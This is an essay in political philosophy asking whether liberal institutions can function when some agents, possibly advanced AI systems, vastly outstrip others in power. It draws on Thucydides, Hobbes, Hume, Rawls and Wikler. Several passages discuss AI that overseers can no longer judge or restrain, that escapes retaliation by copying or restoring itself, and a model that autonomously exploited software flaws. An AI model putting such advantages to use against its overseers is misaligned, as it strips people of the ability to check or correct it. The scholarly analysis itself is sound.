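# Can Liberal Institutions Work When Some Agents Are Far More Powerful Than Others?

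## What the question asks

Liberal political theory gives every person the same basic rights and leaves much of social life to contracts, competition and elections. Many arguments for this arrangement assume that nobody is strong enough to ignore everybody else. Whether it can work without that assumption is an old problem, and a famous early statement of it comes from the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens, which ruled a naval empire, sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had refused to join the empire. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys, who in Thucydides' *The Melian Dialogue* ask the Melians to leave right and wrong out of the discussion, since practical people know that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel".

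The Melians replied that even a purely self-interested Athens should want people in danger to be able to appeal to fair play, because Athens might fall one day and others would take revenge. The Athenian envoys answered that they worried less about Sparta than about a revolt by their own subjects, who would take a neutral Melos as a sign that Athens was afraid. They offered to let the Melians keep their property if they became allies and paid tribute. The Melians refused, held out under siege and then surrendered. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves and later settled 500 colonists on the island. Thucydides composed the exchange himself, so it is better evidence of how a Greek historian understood power than of what anyone said on Melos.

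If the envoys were right, only parties of similar strength grant one another equal rights, and a party that became stronger than the rest would have no reason to keep granting them.

### What liberal institutions do

Liberal institutions are equal basic rights, the rule of law, private property and contract, competitive markets, and elected government with limited powers. Liberals have never agreed on how these fit together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996, revised February 2026) describes several functions that most liberals would recognise. The institutions hold rulers to rules, as when the long argument that Magna Carta opened in 1215 ended with the English king bound by law. They protect everyone's liberty on the same terms. Property and contract let people use their labour and savings as they see fit, without a superior's permission. Private ownership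 also spreads power. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued, for example, that a free press is impossible where the government controls the printing presses.

Power is the ability to get one's way against others' resistance, whether by force, wealth, knowledge or position. It is roughly equal when no agent can dominate the rest and the others, acting together, can stop any one of them. The question is complicated because liberal institutions partly rely on this rough equality and partly produce it. A court can make a rich man pay his debts because he is weaker than the state behind the court, and wide ownership of property helps to keep him weaker. So a gap in power might be too large for the institutions to work from the start, or it might begin small and grow faster than they can reduce it.

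Early liberals worried more about poverty and personal dependency than about inequality, according to The American Prospect's *Liberal Idea* (1991). They therefore wanted property to be widely held, rather than wealth to be equal, along with enforceable contracts and free entry into trades. Someone with savings and a choice of employers can leave a bad one. By the early twentieth century, the "new" liberals thought that property rights themselves fostered an unjust inequality of power and left the working class equal only on paper. Hayek answered that freedom and wealth are both good but different. Much of this quarrel is about when a gap in wealth becomes a gap in power, and neither camp had in mind a private party that the state could not restrain.

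### Three equalities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality calls "equal" an incomplete predicate, meaning that anyone who uses the word must say in what respect things are equal. Agents in liberal institutions can be equal in three distinct respects: status, legal standing and power.

Equal status means having the same basic moral and legal claims as others, whatever one's power or ability. In the lectures *What Makes Us Equal?*, Waldron calls its moral core "basic equality", an equality of worth and dignity, as distinct from the surface-level equalities and inequalities that people usually argue about. Philosophers dispute what basic equality rests on. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) works from John Rawls's influential view that two capacities are necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society: a sense of justice, and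 a conception of the good, roughly a view of what makes a life worth living. On that test, an agent far stronger than everyone else could lack equal status, and a physically helpless one could have it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that today's AI agents lack the two capacities, but that a future system could have both without being superintelligent, as ordinary humans do.

Equal legal standing means that the same rules and courts apply to everyone. Parties with very unequal power can have it, though not always comfortably. In an earlier speech in Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, which contains the dialogue, Athenian speakers complain about the weaker peoples they rule. The speakers claim that these peoples resented a small loss in a lawsuit more than they would have resented open robbery, because Athens dealt with them on equal terms. People see a wrong as an injustice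 when an equal commits it, they say, but as a necessity when someone stronger does. They add that those with "the power to compel" need not go to law at all. By their own account, then, Athens granted the weaker side legal equality as a favour and could withdraw it.

Rough equality of power concerns what agents can do to one another, and by itself it implies nothing about what they owe one another. The two are easy to confuse because "power" can mean either strength or authority. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) describes the natural condition of mankind as one in which "all the power and jurisdiction is reciprocal, no one having more than another". "Power" here probably means authority, since Locke has just defined political power as a *right* to make laws and attach penalties to them. On that reading, nobody is born with authority over anybody else, however unequal their strength.

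The Athenian envoys at Melos conclude from unequal power that justice is irrelevant, but they don't give the argument this step needs. The new liberals complained of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that parties with equal legal standing also meet as equals in fact.

### When a gap is different in kind

Power has never been equal in liberal societies. *Equality* describes even left-leaning liberals as taking it for granted that major inequalities of income, status and power will always exist. A landlord is usually richer than a tenant, and a government could crush any one of its citizens. A gap in power is therefore not, by itself, evidence against liberal institutions. A capability gap, meaning a difference in what agents are able to do, becomes a difference in power only if nothing checks its use. For example, a heavyweight boxer is strong enough to take what he likes from most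 shops, but he still has to pay.

What would make a gap different in kind, and more than a larger version of the familiar one, is any of these marks:

- No feasible group of others could stop the agent.
- The agent needs nothing that the others supply.
- The others can no longer judge what the agent does.

A large gap in power can remove three things that liberal institutions use. If no group can stop the powerful agent, nobody can enforce a judgment against it. If the agent needs nothing from the weaker side, that side loses the leverage it gets from being able to withhold labour, taxes or military service, or to threaten revolt. If the others cannot judge what the agent does, they cannot tell whether it has kept a promise, or whether they have agreed to something or been manipulated into it.

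Athens had overwhelming power over the Melians in 416 BC, but it had none of these marks. Its envoys wanted tribute, and said that by sparing Melos they "would be able to profit from you". The Melians understood what Athens was doing and why. Others could also stop Athens. In 405 BC the Spartan commander Lysander destroyed the Athenian fleet, and nobody in the city slept on the night the news arrived. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and to many other Greek peoples. Nearly all of Athens's remaining allies deserted it at once. Lysander gathered the Melians he could find and gave them back their island.

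The Melians were right that Athens could fall and would then have reason to fear revenge, but the coalition came eleven years too late to save the men the Athenians killed. Whether a group could "feasibly" stop an agent therefore depends partly on whether it could do so in time. A weak group's leverage over a strong agent can also make that agent harsher towards another weak group. Athens depended on the obedience of its subjects, which is why the envoys refused to leave Melos neutral.

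The remaining mark, the loss of the ability to judge, has received less attention. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar minds. A legislature can hand decisions to central bankers or constitutional judges, who know more about their subject, because it can still watch the results and take the authority back. But a radically more capable agent may come to understand its overseers far better than they understand it.

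Rost then tests an imagined superintelligent authority with binding but limited powers against six requirements that people already apply to unelected bodies or to AI systems, including accountability and the possibility of correction. The authority fails four of them for structural reasons. Two of these failures look fixable through better design. The other two are that citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions and that it would always be superior to them. According to Rost, these require new theory. Checks that normally work independently also start to fail together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The exercise is conceptual, and Rost grants that existing unelected bodies do not meet all six requirements perfectly either.

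If Rost is right about checks failing together, the inability to judge may be the most serious of the marks, because it can cause the others. A coalition that cannot tell whether the agent has broken a rule has no reason to act. An agent that still needs people's labour or votes can get them by misleading people. In ordinary life, though, one mark can be present without the others. A patient cannot check a surgeon's reasoning, but other surgeons can, and the surgeon needs to be paid.

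### Who the strong agent might be

The same questions arise for very different agents, and some of these are much more real in late 2026 than others:

- A state far stronger than any person or firm under it is an ordinary fact, and nearly every state still needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
- Large companies can already outspend and out-argue the individuals they deal with, while governments can still tax them, fine them or break them up.
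- The cognitively enhanced person is hypothetical, since no known drug, implant or genetic change has put anyone's reasoning beyond what other people can check.
- AI systems have large advantages in some fields: Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in 2026 after it had found and exploited serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance beyond a first instruction, but the superintelligence that Rost discusses remains a prospect.
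- A person who commands AI systems exists in a weak form, because people now direct software agents through long tasks, though no ruler or owner has yet been able to do without human staff altogether.

A state, a company and a person with many AI agents all rely on people who can refuse orders, leak or leave, at least until machines do those people's work. An AI system acting alone may have no such people. It is also an open question whether an AI system has claims of its own, while nobody doubts that an enhanced person does.

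### Having claims and having them secured

The envoys' sentence can mean two things, and English translations differ on which. Rex Warner's version, quoted above, makes the standard of justice itself depend on equal power, which suggests that the Melians had no claim at all. Thomas Hobbes, in his 1629 translation, wrote that "justice is then only agreed on when the necessity is equal". Richard Crawley (1914) wrote that right, "as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". Hobbes's and Crawley's wordings are about what people will argue over and settle in practice. They leave open the possibility that Athens wronged the Melians and nobody could do anything about it.

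One question is whether the weak still have claims against an agent that none of them can resist, and another is whether any institution can still secure those claims. The first calls for moral argument, since Athens' military strength doesn't settle whether killing the Melians was unjust. The second depends largely on facts about enforcement, dependence and information. A person can consistently hold that the weak keep all their claims even though no court, market or election protects them. The weak can also be protected without the strong recognising their claims. Had the Melians accepted the Athenian terms, they would have kept their property and their lives for as long as Athens thought the tribute worth having, even if Athens never recognised that it owed them anything.

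In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke writes that a person without a government has a right to his freedom and possessions, but that his enjoyment of it is "very uncertain, and constantly exposed to the invasion of others". The danger he describes comes from equals, since every man is as much a king as his neighbour and most are "no strict observers of equity and justice". Rough equality of power therefore does not secure anyone's rights by itself. On Locke's account, people give up their natural freedom to form a government that will secure their rights, and it has to be stronger than any of them to do so. Liberal theory thus starts with one very powerful agent, which people create on purpose and must then find some way to restrain.

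## Why theories of justice assumed rough equality of power

Locke treated equals as a danger to one another's rights. Thomas Hobbes had built a theory on that danger about forty years earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651), and the theory works only if people are roughly equal. Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others, but he thinks the differences are too small to be decisive, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He adds that minds are even more equal than bodies, since good judgement comes mostly from experience, which everyone gathers at the same rate, and nearly everyone seems content with his own share of judgement.

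At first this equality makes life worse. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Neither can count on winning, so each has reason to strike first and to keep subduing others until he sees nobody left who could threaten him. Hobbes calls the result a war of everyone against everyone, which includes a known readiness to fight as well as actual fighting. Nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can expect to keep the proceeds.

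For Hobbes, the same equality also gives everyone a reason to end this war, because no one, however strong or clever, can expect to live out a natural lifespan while it lasts. He therefore holds that each person should give up the right to take whatever he likes, and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Each should do this only if the others do too, because anyone who did it alone would expose himself to attack.

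In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that a man of "Power Irresistible", strong enough to win the war of all against all outright, would have had no reason not to rule everybody at his own discretion. In Hobbes's view, such a ruler would not be usurping anything, since everyone naturally has a right to rule all the rest and people lay it aside only because they cannot enforce it. This supplies the argument that the Athenian envoys at Melos left out, but it depends on a premise Locke rejected, that nothing is unjust until a common power exists to make laws.

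The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the same fact about people for a more modest purpose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he asked why nearly every legal system restricts violence and protects some form of property and promising. He answered with a short list of obvious facts about people, who mostly want to go on living. The law review article *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) describes these facts as the truisms behind Hart's "minimum content of natural law". One of them is "approximate equality". Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep, so everyone benefits from mutual restraint. Hart noticed that giants who needed little rest might gain more from aggression, and he thought that relations between states came close to this because states differ so much in strength. He also knew that slave-owning societies had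 given the law's protection to only some of their members. An organised group can dominate everyone else even when individuals are roughly equal.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Philosophers call such background facts the circumstances of justice, meaning the conditions under which rules of justice are possible and needed. In the best-known early account, *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. He tests this by changing one condition at a time. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody now claims the air. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would need property no more than a close family does. Hume thinks justice also lapses at the opposite extremes. Survivors of a shipwreck may take whatever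 will save them, and a decent man who has fallen among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword. Justice applies between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not desperately so and people are selfish but able to see the point of rules.

Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker, "both of body and mind", that they can never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could hold possessions only by permission, and human kindness would be the only check on what people did to them. Hume's reason is that using such power never inconveniences those who hold it, so restraints on it would be useless.

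Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He writes that Europeans were "tempted" to "imagine" that American Indians were in it too, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His wording suggests that he thought they were mistaken. Last, he considers women, whom men in many nations have reduced to something like slavery. He thinks men are strong enough to keep this up while they stay united, but that women can usually break up the male "confederacy" and win a share of the rights. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that relations between the sexes prompted the whole passage. Hume's earlier *Treatise* lists scarcity and limited generosity as conditions of justice and does not mention equal power, although it has a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that society places on women. A natural next question was whether women had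 any part in making those rules.

Hume was not endorsing mastery. Course notes from Pomona College set the passage beside his 1752 essay on the population of the ancient world, in which he calls domestic slavery "more cruel and oppressive than any civil subjection whatsoever". He adds that people commonly show little humanity when they have held such authority over others since childhood. This is a problem for the *Enquiry*, because humanity is the only protection the powerless creatures have, and on Hume's own evidence people who hold unlimited power tend to lose it.

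### The argument as a repeated game

A simple game makes Hume's reasoning more exact. Suppose a strong party and a weak party meet repeatedly, and each time either can take from the other or abstain. To use illustrative numbers, the strong party gets 4 in a round when only it takes, 3 when both abstain, P when both take, and less than P when only the weak party takes. Once either has taken, both take in every later round. P therefore measures how well the strong party does after peace breaks down. It is low if the weak party can burn crops, lay ambushes or refuse to work, and it rises as the weak party loses these abilities.

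The other quantity is the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight that the strong party gives to the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.5 a gain next round counts half as much as the same gain now. Abstaining for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Taking now is worth 4 at once and P in every round afterwards, or 4 + δP/(1 − δ). The strong party has reason to go on abstaining only if

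3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − P).

The numerator is the extra gain from taking once, and the denominator is how far the payoff falls from that round to the rounds that follow.

| P | Lowest δ at which abstaining lasts | Value of abstaining at δ = 0.5 | Value of taking at δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 5 |
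| 2 | 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 2/3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 6 | 7 |

When the weak can retaliate effectively (P = 1), even a fairly impatient strong party keeps the peace. At P = 2.5 it has to be twice as patient. At P = 3 patience makes no difference, because the strong party loses nothing from retaliation and always gains exactly 1 by taking. This is Hume's case, in which no inconvenience ever follows from using one's power. At smaller gaps in power, whether peace holds depends on both the size of the gap and the strong party's patience.

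The game leaves out third parties, who might lower P by punishing an attack on someone else. It also fixes the prize at 4. If a single seizure were worth 10, abstaining would require a discount factor of at least 7/9 even at P = 1. The game also assumes that the weak party survives the first attack, but the men of Melos did not. Even when the condition holds, lasting restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two parties who each expect the other to take will both take.

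The game also explains only the motive for keeping the rules, which Hume may have considered a smaller part of justice than his contractarian readers do. *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (Cruise 2020) argues that for Hume, people judge a convention, such as the rules of property, from a general point of view that corrects for their own interests. Self-interest matters because most people will not keep to a convention for long unless each of them benefits. On this reading, the game explains when rules of justice are stable but not why they are good.

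### Strength, dependence and resentment

P can approach 3 either because the weak party cannot do any damage or because the strong party has no use for anything the weak party supplies. Hume's phrase "inferior strength" suggests the first reason. Cruise and the Hume scholar Gerald Postema argue for the second. On their reading, Hume's condition is that the parties depend on each other, whether or not they are equally strong.

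Part of the evidence is how Hume argues. He tests scarcity and generosity by pushing each to both extremes, so the powerless creatures should have an opposite too. Soon afterwards, he describes beings who are each completely self-sufficient, even in reproduction, and says they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. The creatures depend on people for everything and these solitary beings depend on nobody, which suggests that Hume is varying dependence. Cruise also points out that many animals are stronger than people, yet Hume puts animals in the same position as the creatures. In Cruise's view, animals lack the ability to communicate, coordinate and hold others to account well enough to keep up a convention.

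This is a good reading of the structure, but Hume's own example of women counts against the idea that dependence alone is enough. Men needed women, if only to have children, and by his account they still reduced women to near-slavery in many nations. Plantation owners lived off the labour of the people they enslaved. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Baier's version of the condition fits these cases better. She writes that the equality that matters to Hume is the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. This ability is much the same as leverage, and it can come from physical strength, useful labour that people are free to refuse, or skill at dividing their rulers.

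The creatures in Hume's example can feel resentment but cannot act on it. To resent someone is normally to think that he has treated you unjustly, not merely that he has hurt you. If the creatures are right to feel resentment, people have already wronged them, and justice applies before anyone has the power to enforce it. Cruise traces this objection to Thomas Reid, an early critic of Hume, who held that people can recognise an injury without any convention to define it. Cruise answers on Hume's behalf that many injuries do depend on conventions, since nobody can steal where nobody owns anything, and that some injuries are wrong without being unjust. The first answer works for theft but is much less convincing for killing or enslavement, which the victims could resent whatever the local rules of property were.

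### From no mutual gain to no justice

The harder step in Hume's argument is from self-interest to justice. If the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves, they have no self-interested reason to do so, but it does not follow that they owe the weak nothing as a matter of justice. Hume says that rules of justice between people and the weaker creatures he imagines would be "totally useless". They would be useless to the people, but a rule against seizing the creatures' food would be extremely useful to the creatures. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise about whose benefit counts.

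Baier points out that Hume seems to assume conventions will not cover dealings with creatures that have no part in making them. But children make no laws and still have rights under them. She suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Hume is making the weaker claim that conventions serving the strong cannot be relied on to protect the powerless. This is quite plausible as a prediction of what strong agents will do, but it leaves open what they ought to do.

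David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, deliberately supplied the missing premise. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most thorough modern mutual-advantage theory. It treats justice as a set of rules that each party gains by keeping, compared with having no rules. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor 2014) describes Gauthier as assuming that ordinary morality has failed and replacing it with the constraints that a fully rational agent would accept. In his theory, rational agents accept constraints because they gain from cooperating. Gauthier saw that among unequals one party may do best by coercing the other, and he accepted that his theory gives such a party no reason to stop. The weaker party can't appeal to other moral duties either, because, as Taylor notes, justice and morality have the same scope for Hobbes and Gauthier, whereas Hume's creatures can at least appeal to humanity.

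Philosophers dispute how much that appeal is worth. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, worried in 1990 that if only contributors count, people could use those who cannot contribute for experiments or slaughter them for food. Cruise replies that Hume's view does not allow this, because people would disapprove of such treatment from the general point of view, and that disapproval makes it morally wrong. On this view, duties towards people with severe disabilities, future generations and animals could be very strict without being duties of justice. This answers the charge that Hume permits cruelty, but these groups still have no standing to demand good treatment as their right. That leaves them in a weaker position, like a tenant who has no lease and can stay only while a kind landlord feels generous.

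Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, attacked the premise. His *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasts justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality. On the impartial view, just rules are those that people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining power, and people follow them because they want to act in ways they can defend to others. A wide gap in power therefore has no effect on anyone's claims. Barry and other critics also argue that protecting weak people from strong ones is among the main purposes of justice, so mutual-advantage theory fails when people most need it, because its duties disappear when the gap in power is widest.

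Martha Nussbaum made a related argument about disability, poor countries and non-human animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that social contract theories treat the people who make the principles of justice as the same people the principles are meant to benefit. Once the two groups differ, as they do in Baier's example of children, unequal power no longer shows that anybody falls outside justice. Nussbaum started instead from what a creature needs to live with dignity, and held that people cooperate for many reasons besides gain, including compassion and a love of justice.

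I find no way for mutual-advantage theory to rebut these objections without simply insisting on its definition of justice.

Its defenders can fairly reply that an impartial theory specifies what the strong owe but will not move an agent with no wish to justify itself to anybody. Most people have that wish to some degree, but this is a fact about human psychology and might not hold for every powerful agent. Taylor tries to build the motive into the conditions of justice. She rejects the standard accounts, partly because of the people they exclude, and puts solidarity at the centre of her own. But her definition of solidarity includes mutual trust, and people may find it hard to trust someone who could ruin them without losing anything himself.

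Rawls combined both approaches. In section 22 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote it, he describes people's capacities as comparable in that "no one among them can dominate the rest", and says anyone's plans can be blocked by "the united force of others". Rawls used this condition, which closely follows Hume, to explain why people need principles of justice and have reason to accept some. He derived the content of the principles separately, by imagining people choosing them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, so that a strong person could not use his strength to get better terms. He based equal status on the two moral capacities, not on equal power. Rough equality is therefore less important to Rawls's theory than to Hobbes's or Gauthier's. Without it, his principles might still be fair, but the strong would have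 one less reason to agree to live by them.

### Persons outside the circumstances of justice

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine future AI systems that meet Rawls's test for being persons but might not be roughly equal to humans. These systems could split into many identical copies, merge again, restore themselves from a saved version and survive indefinitely. Rough equality among humans depends on their having bodies. A human can be in only one place, will die, and is always open to attack. None of this applies straightforwardly to an agent that can copy itself, even if each copy is no cleverer than an ordinary person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call it an open question whether such an agent would be roughly equal to humans in Rawls's sense.

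Scarcity would also be different for these agents, which would need computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. They and humans would still draw on the same planet's resources, but perhaps without depending on each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more worried that such agents might be able to cooperate but have no need to, and they recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city.

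In the repeated game, an agent that can restore itself from a backup has little to fear from retaliation, and one that can copy itself has less need of other people's work. Both abilities push P towards 3. But an agent that expects to live for centuries may care more about later rounds, which would help to keep the peace at any P below 3, though not once P reached 3.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that persons have claims because of their moral capacities, and that facts about power cannot cancel those claims. Persons outside the circumstances of justice, including humans, would therefore keep theirs. The content of the claims would change, however, since principles designed for mortal beings of similar ability may not suit a community that includes very different ones. They therefore reject simply extending the existing principles to artificial persons, and tentatively favour working out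 new ones. One possibility they raise is a separate constitution for each group, with something like international law between them. They draw on the philosopher G.A. Cohen, who argued that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper principle that does not depend on those facts. If rough equality disappeared, people could return to their basic convictions about fairness and freedom and ask what these require in the new situation.

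Many philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they deny that anything without feelings can be a person, a position Lazar himself defended in 2023. But the point about power does not depend on settling this. A human who somehow gained the same abilities would also fall outside Rawls's circumstances of justice, and hardly anyone would say that she had stopped being a person or that others had lost their claims against her.

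She might or might not respect those claims. A being with a sense of justice can keep fair terms because they are fair, even when it would gain by breaking them, so the motive that the game removes at P = 3 is not the only possible one. But a being can have this capacity and fail to act on it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that present language models reason well about moral questions but are "deeply inconstant" in acting on their reasoning, and that nobody yet knows how to make them act on it consistently.

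## Equal rights among people of very unequal ability

Rawls based equal status on two moral capacities, which vary a great deal from person to person. Some people judge fairness much better than others, and some have thought much harder about what they want from life. If these capacities give people equal status, it isn't obvious why having more of them doesn't give someone higher status.

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls answers with the idea of a range property, which everything within a certain range of some underlying measure has equally. His example is the property of being inside a circle. Points inside the circle lie at different distances from the centre, but they are all equally inside it. In the same way, anyone whose moral capacities reach a certain minimum is a moral person with a claim to the same basic liberties as everybody else. Someone with an exceptional sense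 of justice may make a better judge and may get the benefits of that post, but gets no extra basic rights.

The circle shows that the idea is coherent, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care whether a point is inside the circle and ignore how far it is from the centre. The political philosopher Ian Carter offers a reason in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argues that respecting persons means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents. On this view, which he calls opacity respect, the state may check that someone reaches the minimum, but it should not grade the abilities of people above it. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, uses the idea to argue that forcing criminal offenders to undergo treatments that act on the brain violates the respect the state owes them.

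Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, says that we can attend only to the range property while admitting that people differ in the abilities beneath it. He adds that a person's status is, and should be, socially constructed to rest on the range property alone. On this view, people partly create equal status by how they treat one another, and a society could stop creating it.

Critics objected that opacity respect would forbid ordinary judgements of ability, such as those a teacher or an employer makes. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by separating two versions of the view. In one, only the state owes people opacity. In the other, individuals owe it too, but only towards one another's basic capacities as agents, while the state must also ignore certain further abilities. This choice matters if the strong agent is a company. Under the state-only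 version, a firm that graded its customers' reasoning ability to decide how to treat them would not violate opacity respect.

### From the farm to the city

All of this assumes that the minimum stays put. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that it might not, in a chapter whose subtitle asks whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. His subject is paternalism, which means interfering with a person against her will for her own good. The chapter extends his earlier work on adults with mild intellectual disabilities, and its argument has four steps:

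1. Societies already restrict the liberties of adults whom they judge mentally incompetent. They may stop them from voting or from making certain financial decisions, and may even limit where they go. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle.
2. Competence depends on a person's surroundings as well as on her mind. Wikler's example is someone with a mild disability who doesn't seem slow on a farm, but does as soon as he moves to a city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and he can't cope there safely.
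3. If most people enhanced their intelligence, they too would arrange society to suit themselves, and ordinary life might become too demanding for adults of today's normal ability.
4. The reasons for restricting people who are incompetent now would then apply equally to those normal adults.

Wikler asks whether an enhanced majority would be within its rights to treat everyone else paternalistically, and he answers "In a word: yes" in a passage that Hanson (2009) reproduces in *Future Incompetence*. Bostrom and Savulescu (2009), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, describe his conclusion as more tentative, but also as going further in one respect, because the enhanced might under some circumstances have a *duty* to treat others this way.

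Wikler considers two accounts of competence and finds that neither protects normal adults. On a relative account, people may restrict someone because their judgement is much better than hers. Paternalism often does rest on such comparisons. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, points out that a financial expert could act paternalistically towards a person who is merely competent with money, as well as towards a complete novice. On a threshold account, a person needs only enough ability for the tasks of ordinary life, and extra ability makes no difference to her rights. But how much ability is enough depends on how difficult those tasks are, so harder tasks could leave normal adults below the threshold.

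Suppose, for illustration, that a single score could measure mental ability. The table shows what happens to a woman whose score stays at 100 as the people around her change.

| Rule for restricting someone | Most people score 100 and ordinary tasks need 70 | Most people score 180 and ordinary tasks need 130 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She scores at least 40 below most people | Keeps her liberties | Loses them |
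| She scores too low for ordinary tasks | Keeps her liberties | Loses them |
| She scores below a fixed 70 | Keeps her liberties | Keeps them, but can't manage ordinary tasks |

Under the second rule, a wide gap in ability is dangerous only when the abler people are numerous enough, or control enough of the systems that everyone uses, to decide how difficult ordinary life is. If a handful of people scored 180 and everyone else stayed at 100, ordinary tasks would still require a score of about 70, and the woman would be as free as before.

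The third step of the argument is the most open to doubt. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* supports it with the observation that advanced societies seem to require more and more cognitive capacity to manage complex processes. But running a complicated society is harder than living in one. For example, satellite navigation is far harder to build than a paper map but much easier to use. An abler majority would presumably be better than we are at making difficult things simple, so whether normal adults could cope would depend largely on whether the majority made the effort to do this.

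### One patient in two worlds

According to a definition in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, a patient is competent to accept or refuse a treatment if she adequately understands and appreciates the information she receives in a properly conducted consent process, even if she chooses unwisely.

A woman of normal ability has a slow-growing tumour. Today her doctor might offer surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring, and explain the chance of success, the main side effect and the time needed for each, giving her nine facts in all. She can understand them and see how they apply to her own life, so she is competent to choose, even if the doctor thinks she has chosen badly.

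The woman might instead be treated in a hospital that far abler people have built for themselves. Treatment there has 20 components, and the patient can accept or refuse each one, which gives 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible plans. The effect of each component depends on which others she takes. Enhanced patients can work through these interactions and choose a plan within a short appointment, but the woman can't. By the same definition, she is now incompetent to make the decision, although nothing about her has changed.

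The hospital could take the decision away from her, as Wikler's argument would allow. Or it could sort the million plans into three packages and describe each by what she cares about, such as survival, pain and time away from home. She would then be competent to choose. The plan that suits her best might not be among the three, and whoever drew up the packages would have a good deal of influence over her. But patients already accept something like this, since hardly anyone chooses their own dose of anaesthetic. People who choose the aim and leave the means to a specialist have still made a decision.

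In this world, the enhanced majority would bear the burden of providing the simpler version, which they don't need. Streiffer (2010), in a review of the collection *Human Enhancement*, reports that Wikler thinks normal people who insisted on a right to self-determination might impose unfair burdens on the more intelligent. An obvious objection is that the majority caused the problem, and people don't gain authority over someone by making his surroundings too complicated for him to manage.

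Wikler appeals to consistency. Today's majority built the city, and it doesn't accept that people with mild disabilities have a natural right against every arrangement that disadvantages them. He asks whether we would have good reasons to resent the enhanced as self-appointed guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". The challenge is fair, but we could also become consistent by treating people with intellectual disabilities better. Perhaps today's majority owes them simpler forms, plainer contracts and more help than it gives them, in which case an enhanced majority would owe the same to the unenhanced.

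Some bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, hold that a riskier decision requires greater competence. On this view, the patient could also lose authority over ordinary choices because more came to depend on them, even if the choices were no more complicated than they are now. DeMarco argues against this sliding scale in *Competence and Paternalism* (2002).

The patient in the hospital loses authority over one decision. She may still be perfectly able to decide where to live, whom to marry and what to believe. The law has traditionally treated competence as all or nothing, but *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* (the title uses an older term for intellectual disability) argues that laws recognising limited competence, with guardianship to match, can give people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. Applied one decision at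 a time, Wikler's argument supports much narrower restrictions than its conclusion suggests. Those restrictions could still add up if the bank, the school and the tax office also took decisions away from her.

### The reply from classical liberalism

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, accepts the first step of Wikler's argument but rejects the last. Gentzel argues that classical liberalism authorises competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not authorise enhanced people to restrict normal ones. On this view, normal adults already meet the threshold for competence, and they still meet it when other people become more capable.

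The reply needs a kind of competence that doesn't vary with the surroundings. One candidate comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic liberal attack on paternalism, which holds that people should have liberty once they can improve through free and equal discussion. A person who can listen to reasons and change her mind doesn't lose that ability when hospitals become complicated, so this threshold would hardly change.

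Mill's own use of this standard is less reassuring. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", as long as it aimed at their improvement, and he spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The people he left out had no say in where he drew the line. An enhanced majority could likewise claim that normal adults were unable to follow its discussions.

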